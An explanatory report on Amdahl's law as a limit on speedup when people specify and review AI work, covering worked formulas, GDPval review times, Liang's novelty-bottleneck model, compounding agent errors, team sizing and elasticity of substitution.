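# Amdahl's law and the limit on AI speedup when people stay in the workflow

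## What does Amdahl's law say about work shared between people and AI?

Amdahl's law is a formula for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Computer engineers first used it for machines with many processors, which can split some of a program's work among the processors but must run the rest in sequence. The sequential part limits the speedup, however many processors the engineers add. Researchers, software engineers and AI companies now apply the formula to work that people share with AI systems. Typically, a person tells the AI what is wanted, the AI produces a draft, and a person checks and corrects it. Even if the AI's part takes almost no time, the job takes at least as long as the person's part. People also use the formula to forecast how quickly AI research can advance and to estimate how much AI could add to economic output.

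The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, who argued at a 1967 conference against the idea that the future lay in machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) estimated that 40% of the instructions a computer executed went on "housekeeping", the management of data, which a machine apparently had to do in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it leaves 20%, which limits the speedup to 1/0.2, or five times. Cutting it to a third leaves about 13%, which limits the speedup to a little over seven times. He therefore concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the gain from parallel processing to "five to seven times".

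The printed paper contains no equations. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015), Amdahl showed the formula on his slides and used it to argue that the ILLIAC IV, a rival design with 64 processors, would run only two to four times faster than a single processor. Three years later, Willis Ware reproduced the algebra in a report for the research institute RAND and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl (2013) gave the original formula himself in a retrospective on his career.

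### The formula and its ceiling

Suppose a piece of work used to take a time T. People go on doing some of its steps at their old speed, and those steps took a fraction h of T. Call h the human share. AI takes over the rest, a fraction 1 − h, and does it s times faster. The human steps still take hT, and the AI's steps now take (1 − h)T/s. The new time is the sum of the two, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

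speedup = T / (hT + (1 − h)T/s) = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

T cancels, so the speedup does not depend on the length of the job. As s grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit of 1/h.

Suppose a task takes one person ten hours. Specification, which means describing what is wanted in enough detail for someone else to do it, takes one hour. Doing the work takes seven, and review, which means checking, correcting and approving the result, takes two. AI takes over the seven hours of doing, so h is 0.3. If the AI works ten times faster than the person, its part takes 0.7 hours and the whole task takes 3.7, a speedup of 2.7. If it works 100 times faster, the task takes 3.07 hours, a speedup of 3.26. Even if the AI needs no time at all, the task still takes three hours, a speedup of 3.33. Going from 10 to 100 times faster saves 38 minutes,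 and all further improvement in the AI's speed can save only about four more.

If the AI still works at ten times human speed but also takes over the two hours of review, the human share falls to 0.1, the task takes 1.9 hours, and the speedup is 5.26. Even an infinitely fast AI could not reach that speedup with h at 0.3. However, it may not be safe to hand over the review.

| AI's speed on its part (s) | Speedup when h = 0.3 | Speedup when h = 0.1 |
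|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| 10 times | 2.70 | 5.26 |
| 100 times | 3.26 | 9.17 |
| no time at all | 3.33 | 10 |

The returns to faster AI start to fade when s equals (1 − h)/h. At that speed, the AI's steps and the human steps take equally long, and the speedup is exactly half the ceiling. This happens at 2.33 times human speed for h = 0.3 and at nine times for h = 0.1. Beyond that point, the human steps take up most of the remaining time.

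### Review that did not exist before

Popular accounts usually read the human share off the old way of working. The blogger evnm, in *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, explains the law with a recipe: 15 minutes of chopping vegetables and 45 of roasting them. Buying the vegetables ready cut reduces the chopping to one minute, yet the whole falls only from 60 minutes to 46, or 23%. For cooking this is sound, because ready-cut vegetables take no longer to roast. An AI's draft is different, since it can lengthen the steps that come after it. (The same post does mention that language models write bugs quickly, which can mean more rounds of work, but the vegetable sum has no place for them.)

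People who do a job themselves check much of it along the way and know which parts they were unsure of. Someone reviewing an AI's draft starts without that knowledge. Consider another ten-hour task, with one hour of specification, nine hours of doing and no separate review. If AI takes over the nine hours, the original shares of the work give an h of 0.1 and a speedup ceiling of 10. But if the AI's output needs four hours of review and correction, the task takes at least five hours even when the AI works instantly, so the real ceiling is 2.

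To put this into the formula, write r for the new review as a fraction of the old time:

speedup = 1 / (h + r + (1 − h)/s)

The ceiling becomes 1/(h + r), and the speedup can fall below 1. In the example, an AI that does the nine hours of work ten times faster saves 8.1 hours. If the new review and correction take longer than that, the person would have finished sooner without the AI.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives the ceiling on speedup as H/(P + L + V), where H is the time the task takes unaided, and P, L and V are the minutes spent specifying, waiting on the AI and checking in the new workflow. Because the formula doesn't use the shares of time from the old workflow, nobody can work out the ceiling from a time sheet kept before the AI arrived, and someone has to time the checking.

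OpenAI's benchmark GDPval consists of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that an expert needed 404 minutes on average for the 220 tasks they analysed, and that GPT-5 produced its version 90 times faster. The tasks came fully specified, and the 404 minutes include no separate review by a second person. Based on how the time was divided before AI, the human share h would therefore be zero and the speedup would have no ceiling. But experts spent 109 minutes assessing a deliverable. From these figures, Lijo calculates a maximum speedup of 3.56 for GPT-5 and 3.7 for a model that answers instantly.

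Patwardhan and colleagues estimate much lower speedups, because some drafts fail. They suppose that an expert reviews one draft and, if it falls short, does the whole task by hand. Experts rated GPT-5's work better than the human's 39% of the time, and using that as the acceptance rate gives a speedup of 1.12. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, the speedup is 1.39. For the older GPT-4o, whose work won only 12.5% of the time, the two figures are 0.87 and 0.46. An expert who kept asking GPT-4o for new drafts would spend more than 14 hours on a task that takes less than seven by hand.

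These estimates depend on debatable assumptions. The old time leaves out any review of the human expert's own work, which professionals and their supervisors commonly do. If that review also took 109 minutes, the old time would be 513 minutes and the ceiling for an instant model would rise from 3.7 to 4.7. Patwardhan and colleagues also think they penalise the model too heavily, since an expert would improve the prompt after a failure and review faster with practice. But the estimates favour the model by leaving out the time spent writing the specification and the consequences of a catastrophic mistake. On the original figures, a better model than GPT-5 would win more often and bring the speedup closer to 3.7, but could not exceed it while an expert still spent 109 minutes on every output.

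AI can still save a lot of work when it creates heavy new review. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), a mathematics paper, settles a question about a machine-learning algorithm that had been open for nearly 15 years, with AI models producing much of the argument. The researchers found the checking extremely tedious. Asking the models to criticise the proof reduced false claims of success but didn't catch every error. The researchers still judged the work far lighter than writing the proof from scratch. The speedup can't be calculated using Amdahl's law because no one had ever finished the proof unaided, so there is no earlier time to compare with. The researchers also had to wait for the model, whose responses to verification requests averaged almost 36 minutes each and totalled twelve and a half hours.

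### Human hours, elapsed time and throughput

A person need not watch while an AI works, so human hours, the hours people put in, can differ from elapsed time, the calendar time from start to finish. In the first ten-hour example, with AI ten times faster at the doing, the person works for three hours. Human hours have fallen by a factor of 3.33, and a faster AI would not reduce them further. Elapsed time is 3.7 hours at best, a speedup of 2.7, and may be far longer, since a draft that arrives at five in the afternoon can wait until morning for its reviewer.

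Throughput, the amount of work finished per day, is a separate measure. A person who specifies the next task while the AI works on the current one spends no time waiting. In an eight-hour day, someone who used to finish 0.8 of a task can now finish 2.67, which is again a 3.33-fold gain, although each task still takes at least 3.7 hours. A second person working the same way doubles the throughput without making any single task quicker. Across a company, reviewers' time then becomes scarce. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff pushed more code.

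Tasks that queue for the same reviewers can wait longer even when the average task takes less human time. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team as a single server with tasks arriving at random. Most AI drafts need only a quick review, but occasionally an error gets past the reviewer and comes back as a long repair. The average wait depends on how much task lengths vary as well as on their average, because one very long task delays everything behind it.

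An invented example using their formula illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a task arrives every 20 working hours on average. Without AI, each task takes ten hours, and the average wait before anyone starts on it is five hours. With AI, each task takes four hours of review, and one in ten needs another 40 hours of repair. Average human time per task falls from ten hours to eight, but the average wait rises to 8.7 hours, so the average time from arrival to completion rises from 15 hours to 16.7. The result depends on how busy the team is. If a task arrives every 11 hours on average, the team without AI is close to overload, and the same AI cuts the average wait from 50 hours to about 35.

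Time saved with AI raises throughput only if people spend it on more of the same work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed AI users, asking them to estimate their output on particular tasks relative to a baseline of 100 before they had the tools. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, and it was still indistinguishable from zero after adjustment for occupation and industry. People's estimates of their own output are noisy, and noise alone pulls a correlation towards zero. Still, time saved is poor evidence of higher output unless someone has measured the output.

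### The assumptions

The simple formula rests on four assumptions, and each of them can fail.

Amdahl's law treats the human share of the work as fixed. In the ten-hour example, people spend three hours no matter how good the AI becomes, but real reviewers decide how closely to look. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited capacity who chooses how much effort to put into each project. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI lets them put less effort into each project and complete more projects. If the worker overrates the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a more capable AI reduces the total amount of successful work. The human share may also depend on the kind of task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a model with the same structure as Amdahl's, in which the part of the work that is new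 to the AI takes the place of the sequential part of a program.

The law also assumes fixed proportions between the steps, so every finished task needs its hour of specification and two hours of review, however much work the AI does. If extra automated testing can replace some of the human reading, the maximum speedup rises.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work is fixed. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people who get a more powerful computer usually run a bigger problem rather than the old one faster. Someone with a faster AI may likewise take on a larger job.

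Finally, the formula adds up the steps as though each began when the last one ended. If a person reviews the first half of a draft while the AI writes the second half, some or all of the AI's 0.7 hours can add nothing to the elapsed time. Review can also send work back to the start, which repeats the hour of specification. Overlap does not shorten the three human hours, so the elapsed time cannot fall below three hours unless a second person takes on some of that work.

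## Does the human part grow with the amount of work AI does?

Gustafson expected people to take on bigger jobs, but these raise the ceiling only if the human part grows more slowly than the rest. The ten-hour task with three hours of human work has a ceiling of 3.33. Someone with a faster AI might attempt a version that would take twenty hours by hand. If specification and review still take three hours, the ceiling rises to 6.67. If they take six hours, it stays at 3.33, as it would for a job of any size whose human part grew in proportion.

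Jacky Liang argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human effort grows roughly in proportion to the size of a job, as long as the job contains something new to the AI.

### Four kinds of human effort

Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions, so E measures the task's size. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, can infer some of these decisions from its training and what it knows of the person's aims. The person has to supply the rest, a share ν called the novelty fraction, so the effort of specifying the task is νE.

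The agent's output also grows with the task, so someone who inspects a fixed fraction of it does verification work proportional to E. Liang writes this as c_v·E, where c_v depends on how much the person trusts the agent.

Correction also grows with the amount of AI work, because small errors add up. Liang describes the agent's work as a random walk away from what the person intended. If each step adds a random error of typical size σ, the distance after E steps is roughly σ√E. To keep that distance under a tolerance δ, a person has to intervene about every δ²/σ² steps. Halving the error size makes this interval four times longer, but for any given agent the number of interventions still rises in proportion to E, so the cost of correction is c_c·E. Someone also has to break the task into pieces the agent can handle. Liang sets the cost of this decomposition at c_d·E without deriving it, and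 leaves it out of the simulations.

Adding the four terms gives

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

The sum in brackets, the coefficient, is the human effort per decision. Liang counts a decision made without AI as one unit of effort, so the coefficient corresponds to h + r in the formula for a workflow with new review, and the saving in human hours is at most one divided by the coefficient. A better agent lowers the coefficient, and a fall from 1 to 0.1 would be a tenfold gain. But H stops growing with E only if all four terms reach zero. The model has no intermediate case, such as human effort growing with the square root of the task.

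Liang assumes proportional growth and admits this, calling the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". If each decision takes a fixed amount of human time on average, the total has to be proportional to the number of decisions. The result therefore depends on whether the time per decision stays constant as tasks get longer.

### The simulated figures

Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. Specifying a new decision took one unit of human effort, checking any decision took 0.05, and repairing an error took 2. The ordinary agent got 95% of routine decisions and 30% of new ones right. A more capable agent got 99% and 70% right, caught 80% of its own errors, and took only 0.02 units per decision to check. Each ceiling in the table is one divided by Liang's figure for H/E.

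| Agent | Novelty fraction (ν) | Human effort per decision (H/E) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.377 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.841 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 1.990 | 0.50 |
| More capable | 0.3 | 0.360 | 2.78 |

These numbers illustrate the model but are not evidence for it, since Liang chose every input and nobody did any of the tasks. A few lines of arithmetic give almost the same answers. For the ordinary agent at ν = 0.3, specification contributes 0.3 and checking 0.05. The agent gets 24.5% of decisions wrong, which adds 0.49, for a total of 0.84.

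At ν = 0.8, repairs account for 1.14 of the 1.99, because the agent gets 70% of new decisions wrong even after the person has specified them. If it always carried out specified decisions correctly, the total would be 0.87, and AI would save a little effort instead of doubling the work, as in the simulation. For the more capable agent, specification accounts for 0.30 of the 0.36, so better execution alone could never raise its ceiling above 3.33. The 80% self-correction rate looks generous for an agent with no outside check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long AI tasks, describes a comparison of three older models in which the strongest, at 94% accuracy, repaired only 16.7% of its own mistakes, while a model with 66% accuracy repaired 26.8%.

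Usage data suggest that the coefficient is falling. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December, the company's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session with its coding agent, Claude Code, to 3.3 times, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that rebuilds real coding sessions with a simulated user, agents that performed better drew fewer corrections. Neither source measures how human effort changes as the same kind of task gets longer. Nor do the field studies that Liang cites, including a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. That slowdown means the coefficient was above 1, whatever the rate of growth.

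### Errors over many steps

Liang gives another reason why correction grows. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result, it completes E steps correctly with probability p^E. A 100-step task succeeds 36.6% of the time when p is 99% and 0.6% of the time when p is 95%. A person who wants each stretch of work to have an 80% chance of being right must check once every 22 steps when p is 99% and once every four steps when it is 95%. At 99%, a 1,000-step task needs about 45 checks, and a 10,000-step task needs about 450.

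Liang also claims that better agents lengthen the interval between checks only slowly, but the formula implies otherwise. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the interval is 223 steps, ten times as long as at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation, in which an agent with per-step accuracy p has probability s of completing a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The paper's conclusion is hopeful, because a small gain in accuracy near 100% greatly lengthens the tasks an agent can finish. If people attempt tasks ten times longer with an agent that makes a tenth of the errors, the number of checks stays the same. But each check covers ten times as much output, so human time stays level only if people can check that output in the same time.

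The formula also requires that every step carry the same risk, regardless of what happened before. Sinha and colleagues tested this by asking models to keep a running sum, with the plan and all the numbers supplied. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but among those run without step-by-step reasoning, even the best fell below 50% within 15 turns. Planting errors in a model's earlier answers caused it to make more errors later, except in models that reasoned before answering. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports on 23,392 agent runs with ten models, in which average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, compared with the 33.0% predicted by compounding its short-task rate. Three of the strongest models still succeeded on at least 79% of the longest tasks.

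Other evidence has pointed the other way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need. Ord withdrew that model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. A falling rate would let people space their checks further apart as the work went on. But tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same pattern. Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks to test which explanation was right. For five leading models in an older release of METR's data, the runs gave evidence against a falling rate,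 but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The 36.6% is therefore best treated as a baseline.

Compounding errors need not require more human checks if machines can correct them at each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With twenty disks, it takes just over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate AI call and kept sampling answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. By their formula, if each answer is right 99% of the time and the winner needs a lead of two, the wrong move wins about once in 10,000 steps. A 100-step task then succeeds about 99% of the time, compared with 36.6% without voting. The system finished the whole puzzle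 without an error. People had still decided in advance what counted as a step, which is harder in most real projects.

Majority voting works only if the model's most likely answer is the right one. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors on long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps, and that a model that is consistently wrong on one of them fails even with voting.

### Teams

A company that wants a job done sooner can put more people on it. Liang extends the model to n people, each working with agents, and writes the elapsed time as

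T = cE/n + βn + γτn

Here c is the human effort per decision, β is the effort of coordinating with each colleague, τ is how many times more each person produces with agents, and γ is the effort of integrating a colleague's output. Adding people shrinks the first term and enlarges the other two. The best team size is √(cE/(β + γτ)). Liang sets E at 5,000, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, except that γ is zero when nobody uses AI.

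| Output per person (τ) | Human effort per decision (c) | Best team | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60 | 84 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 32 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 18 | 55 |

If the 100 people who did the job without AI kept working together after a tenfold improvement, they would need 155 units of time instead of 100, with 5 spent on the work itself and 150 on dealing with one another's output. A team of 18 would still only cut the time from 100 to about 55. Further improvement adds little. The time can never drop below about 45, because c falls exactly as fast as τ rises as Liang's agents get better.

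Human hours fall much further, from 10,000 person-units (100 people for 100 units) to about 1,000 (18 people for 55 units). The other 82 people are free for other work, so a company with about five such jobs could run them side by side and raise its throughput about tenfold.

Liang chose the values of β and γ for illustration. Setting γ to zero only in the case without AI is hard to defend, because people also have to integrate work done by hand. If γ is 0.1 in that case too, the best team without AI has 91 people and takes 110 units, so the tenfold improvement halves the elapsed time. The result depends more on the assumption that every person must integrate every colleague's output and that AI can't help with this. If integration took no time, the best team with the strongest agents would have 32 people and finish in 32 units.

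### If the assumptions fail

Liang lists five assumptions and considers what would happen without each.

The model treats decisions as independent, so a person must specify each one. In practice, one instruction near the top of a project can settle many decisions below it. Liang accepts that this could cut specification by a large factor but expects it to still grow almost in proportion to the work. Suppose, as an invented example, that each choice opens ten more detailed ones, and the AI can infer half of those and everything that follows from them. The person then settles 625 of the 10,000 final decisions in a job with four levels, or 6.25%, and 15,625 of a million in a job with six levels, or 1.6%. Human effort still grows without limit, but the human share shrinks as the job gets bigger, a combination the model rules out. The nearest measurement is in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent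 returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). This is consistent with people settling the higher-level choices and AI filling in the details, but an AI model classified the decisions, and the averages don't show whether the human share falls in larger projects.

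Liang also assumes the AI either can or cannot infer each decision, but an agent may guess some of them correctly 70% of the time. Imperfect guessing lowers the coefficient without changing the growth, because each decision still has some chance of needing a person. In another simulation, H/E was 0.151 with an agent that inferred 90% of what the person wanted and 0.060 with one that inferred 99%, of which checking made up 0.05. The person may also not know which guesses were wrong, so they may have to spend on review the effort they saved on specification. Agents can reduce this effort by asking at the right moment. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, found that coding agents rarely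 stopped to ask, and that users corrected them, reported failures or interrupted them in about half of all turns.

The assumption that a person must inspect the output to verify it fails when a machine can check the result, as with a mathematical proof or code with good tests. In Liang's formula, H/E at ν = 0.3 falls from 0.37 when nothing is machine-checkable to 0.08 when everything is, which raises the ceiling on speedup from 2.7 to 12.5. The formula assumes that automatic checks also remove 80% of the specification effort. This is hard to reconcile with Liang's own argument that a test can show whether an answer is right without giving the agent the right answer. Someone also has to write the test, which is itself a form of specification.

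Verification can also shrink because people stop checking work that still needs it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive, firms come under pressure to use output that nobody has verified. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. One of its explanations is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People therefore do seem to put less effort into each step of harder work, but the figures don't establish that the work needed less checking.

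The model assumes that the person knows what they want at the start. Liang thinks that relaxing this assumption strengthens the argument, because someone who discovers what they want by seeing partial results has to stay involved throughout. In the example, a person tells an agent to spend $10,000 building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal takes one sentence to state and one number to check, but the person may still object if the agent proposes a legally doubtful product or one that will collapse after six months. Liang expects more such objections as the work gets more complex but gives no evidence of how fast they increase. Outright changes of goal seem uncommon in coding. Baumann and colleagues classified users as changing their minds in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0% of the others. Among the interruptions that Anthropic studied,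 5% were to change requirements. These figures would miss a newly discovered preference that the user expressed as an ordinary correction. Liang agrees that human effort need not grow at all when the goal is fully stated and a machine can score the result, as in tuning the settings of a machine-learning model.

Finally, Liang assumes that the agent does not learn during a task, and considers this the assumption most likely to fail eventually. If the chance that the t-th decision is new falls in proportion to 1/t, total specification grows only with the logarithm of E. A task of 1,000 decisions would need about 7.5 units of specification, and a task of a million about 14.4. For total human effort to grow this slowly, checking and correction would have to shrink in the same way. Today's agents keep earlier instructions in their working context and stored notes, but use them unreliably. *The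 Horizon Gap* cites a benchmark with competing and outdated facts, on which seven memory systems averaged 27.9% accuracy.

### Shared context and repeated tasks

*Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) is mainly about learning from one task to the next. Loosmore defines leverage as the human work an agent displaces divided by the human time spent on planning, interruptions and review. An agent needs a certain amount of information to succeed, and the person can supply it before, during or after the work. A vague instruction therefore saves little time, because the person has to supply the missing information later by answering questions or making corrections, which often takes longer.

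A person can say less to an agent that already has the company's templates and notes from earlier projects. Loosmore argues that as this shared context accumulates, interruptions and review approach zero, while planning falls to a floor that depends on how much about the task is new and how fast a person can express it. He puts the limit for speech at about 20 bits per second. This planning floor plays the same role as Liang's ν. Loosmore expects automated checks and other AI systems to absorb review, but Liang accepts this only when machines can check the output or the person has good reason to trust the agent.

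The disagreement matters most for recurring work. Suppose a weekly report takes five hours by hand, one hour to specify for an agent and ten minutes to review. For a single report, leverage is 4.3. If the same specification is used for a year's 52 reports, leverage rises to about 27. As long as every report needs ten minutes of review, leverage can't exceed 30. If review is no longer needed, leverage keeps rising with each report until something changes, such as the data format, and a person has to revise the instructions.

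Repetition spreads the effort spent on what is new over more work, but for a single large project, Loosmore's ceiling still depends on how much new information the project contains. If that amount doubles whenever the project doubles, his ceiling stays the same, as Liang's does. Loosmore reports no measurements and assumes that the agent succeeds. He lists how to measure a task's new information as an open problem, and suggests defining it as the uncertainty that remains in the task description given what the agent already knows.

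## Can gains in one part of the work make up for slowness in another?

In Amdahl's formula and Liang's model, each finished job takes a fixed amount of human work. Real work is often more flexible, because fast AI work such as automated testing can replace some of the human work. How much this raises the limit on speedup depends on how easily AI work can replace human work.

### The elasticity of substitution

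Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. (Liang's σ, the size of a random error, is unrelated.) Suppose AI makes drafting 100 times faster. If σ is 0, people use the same amount of drafting for each hour of review as before, just as they would still buy left and right shoes in equal numbers if left shoes became cheaper. If σ is 0.5, they use 100^0.5, or ten, times as much drafting per hour of review. If σ is 1, they use 100 times as much. If σ is above 1, they use more than 100 times as much and give up much of the review.

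A production function is a formula for the output that a set of inputs yields. The constant-elasticity version keeps σ the same whatever the mix. Let x be the amount of work done on the human steps and a the amount done on the AI's steps, each as a multiple of its old amount. Then

output = [h·x^ρ + (1 − h)·a^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In the old workflow x and a are both 1, so output is 1. The weights are the old shares of time, which is correct if people divided their time before AI so that an extra minute was worth the same on either kind of step. When σ is close to 0, output is close to the smaller of x and a, which is the fixed-proportions case.

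### The generalised ceiling

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a^ρ shrinks towards zero as the AI does more and more work. Only the human term is left:

highest output = x · h^(1/ρ) = x · h^(−σ/(1−σ))

The value of x depends on what happens to the time that AI frees. If none of it can move to the human steps, x stays at 1 and the ceiling is h^(−σ/(1−σ)). If all of it can move, people who used to give a fraction h of their time to the human steps now give all of it. That makes x equal to 1/h, and the ceiling becomes

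(1/h) · h^(−σ/(1−σ)) = h^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, this equals Amdahl's 1/h. The formula gives output in a fixed time, but because doubling both inputs doubles the output, producing ten times as much in the same time is equivalent to producing the original amount in a tenth of the time.

For an AI of limited speed, Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, gives the speedup for someone who divides their time as well as possible. In this report's symbols it is

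speedup = [h + (1 − h)·s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Amdahl's formula is again the case σ = 0. At σ = 1 the expression becomes s^(1−h), which grows without limit as s increases. The table gives the results for h = 0.1. The three columns for AI speed assume that time can be reallocated freely.

| σ | AI 2 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Ceiling if time can move | Ceiling if time cannot move |
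|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 6.02 | 15.4 | 21.5 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 6.76 | 27.7 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 7.94 | 63.1 | none | none |

When the AI is twice as fast as a person, σ makes almost no difference. When it is 100 times as fast, the speedup at σ = 1 is nearly seven times the speedup at σ = 0. Raising σ from 0 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 10 to 100, but the higher ceiling is much harder to approach. An AI nine times as fast as a person gets halfway to the ceiling at σ = 0, while at σ = 0.5 it has to be about 470 times as fast.

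A value of σ is easier to judge when converted into minutes. Consider a ten-hour task with one hour of human work. At σ = 0, every finished task needs that hour. At σ = 0.25, unlimited AI work would cut that hour to 28 minutes, and at σ = 0.5 to six minutes. At σ = 0.9 the formula still gives a ceiling on the speedup, but it implies about four millionths of a second of human time per task, which is too little to take literally.

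### Old tasks and new ones

A worker with a faster AI can always keep the old mix of steps and get the speedup Amdahl's law predicts. If they choose a different mix, it should be because they gain more from it. For a given AI speed and share of working time that can move to the AI, Amdahl's formula therefore gives the minimum gain for a well-organised worker.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the gain on the old tasks, the gain in value and the gain on the new tasks. In its example with σ = 0.5 and an AI 100 times faster, people do the old bundle of work 9.2 times faster and produce 27.7 times as much value per day. The work they now choose to do would have taken 48 times as long by hand, because they do far more of the tasks that AI speeds up.

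A worker who asks "how long would this have taken me without AI?" measures the gain on the new tasks, which overstates the gain in value. Cunningham and Whitfill call cases where the overstatement is large "Cadillac tasks". Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a web page for following long AI runs and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check. People do such tasks because AI has made them quick, and the results may be worth very little.

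### Whether freed time can move

The last two columns of the table differ by a factor of ten, which is 1/h, entirely because time is moved to the human steps. Amdahl's ceiling also depends on moving time, because at σ = 0 a team that spends the same hours on its human steps as before finishes the same number of tasks, however fast the AI is.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, derive the ceiling that applies when people cannot move their time from one part of the work to another. They model software as a series of stages, from lines of code to released products, and hold human effort at the later stages fixed. They acknowledge that developers would shift their effort in practice, but chose the simpler version because the full problem has no neat solution. They also estimate σ at 0.25 from data on GitHub developers.

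Most workplaces fall between these extremes. A researcher who no longer types code can spend that time thinking about results. But a company whose junior programmers now write code faster cannot quickly turn them into senior reviewers, or lend them to a regulator that has to approve the product. If a team can spend k times as long on the human steps, the ceiling is k times the figure in the last column. With σ = 0.25 and twice the reviewing time, the ceiling is 4.3.

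Work may also pass through several human stages in a row, and each one reduces the gain. Suppose σ is 0.25 at every stage, human effort has a weight of 10% at each, and workers cannot reallocate their time. An unlimited gain in writing code then becomes a 2.15-fold gain after the first human stage, 1.74-fold after the second and 1.55-fold after the third. Together, the three stages are equivalent to one stage with a human weight of 27%. As Demirer and colleagues point out, a modest improvement near the end of the chain can therefore raise final output more than a large one near the start.

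All of these ceilings leave out the human time that extra AI work can take up. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, an AI's output at a stage counts only after a person has reviewed it, and more output takes more review. If checking a draft takes a tenth as long as writing it by hand, the drafting step can speed up at most tenfold, even if the AI answers instantly. With h = 0.1 and time that can move between steps, the overall speedup is then at most 5.3 if σ is 0 and 7.9 if σ is 1. Faster checking would help this team more than a higher σ.

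### The case for substitution

People chose their mix of steps when every step ran at its old speed, and some slow steps were worth doing only because they took little time compared with the rest. An hour of planning is worthwhile if it prevents a wasted nine-hour draft. When a draft takes a minute, the person can skip the plan, ask for five versions and keep the best. If choosing takes 20 minutes, human time falls from 60 minutes to 20, and the maximum speedup on the ten-hour task rises from 10 times to 30 times. Because nobody had a reason to skip planning before AI, it would look like an unavoidable tenth of the job on a time sheet from that period.

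The same reasoning appears in forecasts of AI research, where some people expect that choosing experiments better will make up for their slowness. It also appears in economics. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects "weak links", the tasks that AI has not automated, to hold back growth for a long time. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes production needs a fixed set of tasks.

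Kwa's note contains some evidence against strictly fixed proportions (σ = 0). Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only that half. If σ were 0, code output could at most double, because even instant coding would only let people double the time they spend on everything else. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise requires coding to be about 114 times faster and to take only 3.5% of people's time, which Kwa finds implausible. At σ = 0.5, it requires coding to be 23 times faster and to take 17% of their time. Kwa concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

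Kwa acknowledges, though, that lines of code are a poor measure. In METR's trial with open-source developers, those using AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable work. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, which is still too large for σ = 0. Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush thinks that much of the extra code may have little value, and that the real increase might be closer to 2.5 times. Fixed proportions would allow that increase if coding had taken 60% of the time instead of half. AI may also have sped up the other work. The data count against a strict ceiling of 2 on code output, but Kwa's lower limit for σ depends on the coding share Kwa chose and on treating new code as equal to old.

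### Steps that nothing replaces

Other steps have no substitute. If the law requires a named engineer to sign off a design, running a thousand extra simulations does not remove that requirement. Jones gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

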